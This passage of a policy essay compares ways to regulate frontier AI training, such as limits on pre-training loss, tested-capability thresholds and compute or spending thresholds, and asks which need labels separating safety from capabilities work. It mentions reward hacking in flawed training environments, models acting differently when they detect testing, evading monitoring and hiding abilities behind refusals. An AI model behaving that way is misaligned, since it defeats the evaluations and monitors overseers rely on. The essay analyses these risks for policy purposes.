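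Kaplan also worries that if a limit covered only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The company's study of reward hacking makes this concern plausible, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than pre-training per unit of capability gained, which would have to be true for the argument to work.

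If a regulator also restricted all reinforcement learning, the limit would cover training against deception. To exempt that training, the regulator would again have to label work as safety or capabilities.

Kaplan wants to track three things in addition to the loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All of these are results, so no one has to decide what a training run was for. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so the two disagree less than the exchange might suggest.

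Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss even though they think it plausible that post-training alone could turn a current pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit. They also expect companies to keep discovering better pre-training methods that the limit bars them from using, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities if the limit ended or somebody stole the methods. They argue that an incomplete limit would still gain some time and give people a standard to improve. They would want a reasonable third party to apply it, but they prefer other policies, including the compute caps that Dean and Larsen designed.

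### Tested capabilities and total spending

A threshold based on tested capabilities applies to the finished model, so it covers gains from post-training that a limit on pre-training loss would miss. GRPO on mathematics counts toward the threshold only to the extent that it makes the model better at something the test measures. Safety training that removes knowledge useful for biological weapons can bring a model back under the threshold, and the regulator doesn't need to know why the company did the training.

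The test has to measure what a model can do, including abilities hidden by its refusals. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score low, but its score may rise once someone bypasses the refusals. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, mentions giving outside parties access to versions with reduced safeguards. Testers would need such access to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but refuses to use it.

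Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as the loss falls. A company whose model must stay below a threshold has little reason to look hard for the model's full abilities. Test results are also available only after at least some training, so a capability threshold is better suited to controlling a model's release, or the next stage of training, than to preventing a run from starting.

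Anthropic's framework mainly uses thresholds that are easier to check. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and let an independent evaluator examine them. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

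The spending criterion counts salaries and chips for all four jobs, so relabeling "capabilities" spending as "safety" in the accounts doesn't change the total. A company could still try to move costs out of research and development, for instance by recording an experiment as customer service, but auditors are more familiar with that problem.

Total spending is a poor measure of danger, though. A company that spends $950 million on AI research and then adds $100 million of safety research would cross the $1 billion threshold because of the safety research. That does little harm if the company must then test and publish. But if $1 billion were a limit on spending, the company would have to cut other research to pay for the safety work, and might well decide against it.

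| Rule | How it treats the four jobs | What it gains by ignoring intent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Counts most training, but often not reward-model research | Known roughly in advance and easy to audit | Treats all operations as equally useful; the EU's wording still refers to intent |
| Limit on pre-training loss | Counts none of them | Leaves safety training unrestricted | Leaves reinforcement learning for capabilities unrestricted too |
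| Tested-capability threshold | Counts whatever changes the finished model's scores | Registers gains from any method | Depends on thorough tests, and comes late |
| Total research spending | Counts all of them | Relabelling research changes nothing | Says little about danger, and a ceiling would discourage safety research |

Spending and compute are probably good enough for deciding which companies a regulator should watch, since a developer that exceeds the threshold by accident loses fairly little. Deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release requires testing what it can do.

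### Where a label is still necessary

None of these thresholds helps a government that wants more safety research. If it distributes $100 million in proportion to total research spending, most of the money will go to companies training more capable models. To direct the money to safety research, somebody has to decide what qualifies. The same is true of tax credits for safety research and of the minimum shares of compute that some pacing proposals reserve for it.

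A cap on capabilities work also needs a label if it exempts any safety work, as Westover and Sheffield propose.

Pachocki's proposal also requires a judgment about safety, but that judgment is about a result, namely whether monitoring has improved enough to lift the limit. If developers had to show that a new monitor catches a given share of planted sabotage attempts, nobody would need to know which budget funded the monitor or whether the same research also improved the company's products.

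Purpose is a more reasonable test for a funder than for a regulator enforcing a cap. A funder can reject a proposal, require the researchers to publish, and withhold the next payment if the experiments don't address the stated problem. It doesn't have to classify everything else the laboratory does. Its mistakes are also less harmful, since a badly chosen grant wastes some money, while a wrongly exempted training run could produce the model that the cap was supposed to delay.

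A safety funder would have good reason to pay for the training against deception and little reason to pay for GRPO on mathematics. Customers already pay for PPO on general preferences. The reward-model research is the hardest of the four to judge. A funder could reasonably support it if the researchers named an oversight failure they expected to fix and tested whether they had fixed it, even if the model also became more skilled. A regulator enforcing a cap should count the same project as capabilities work.
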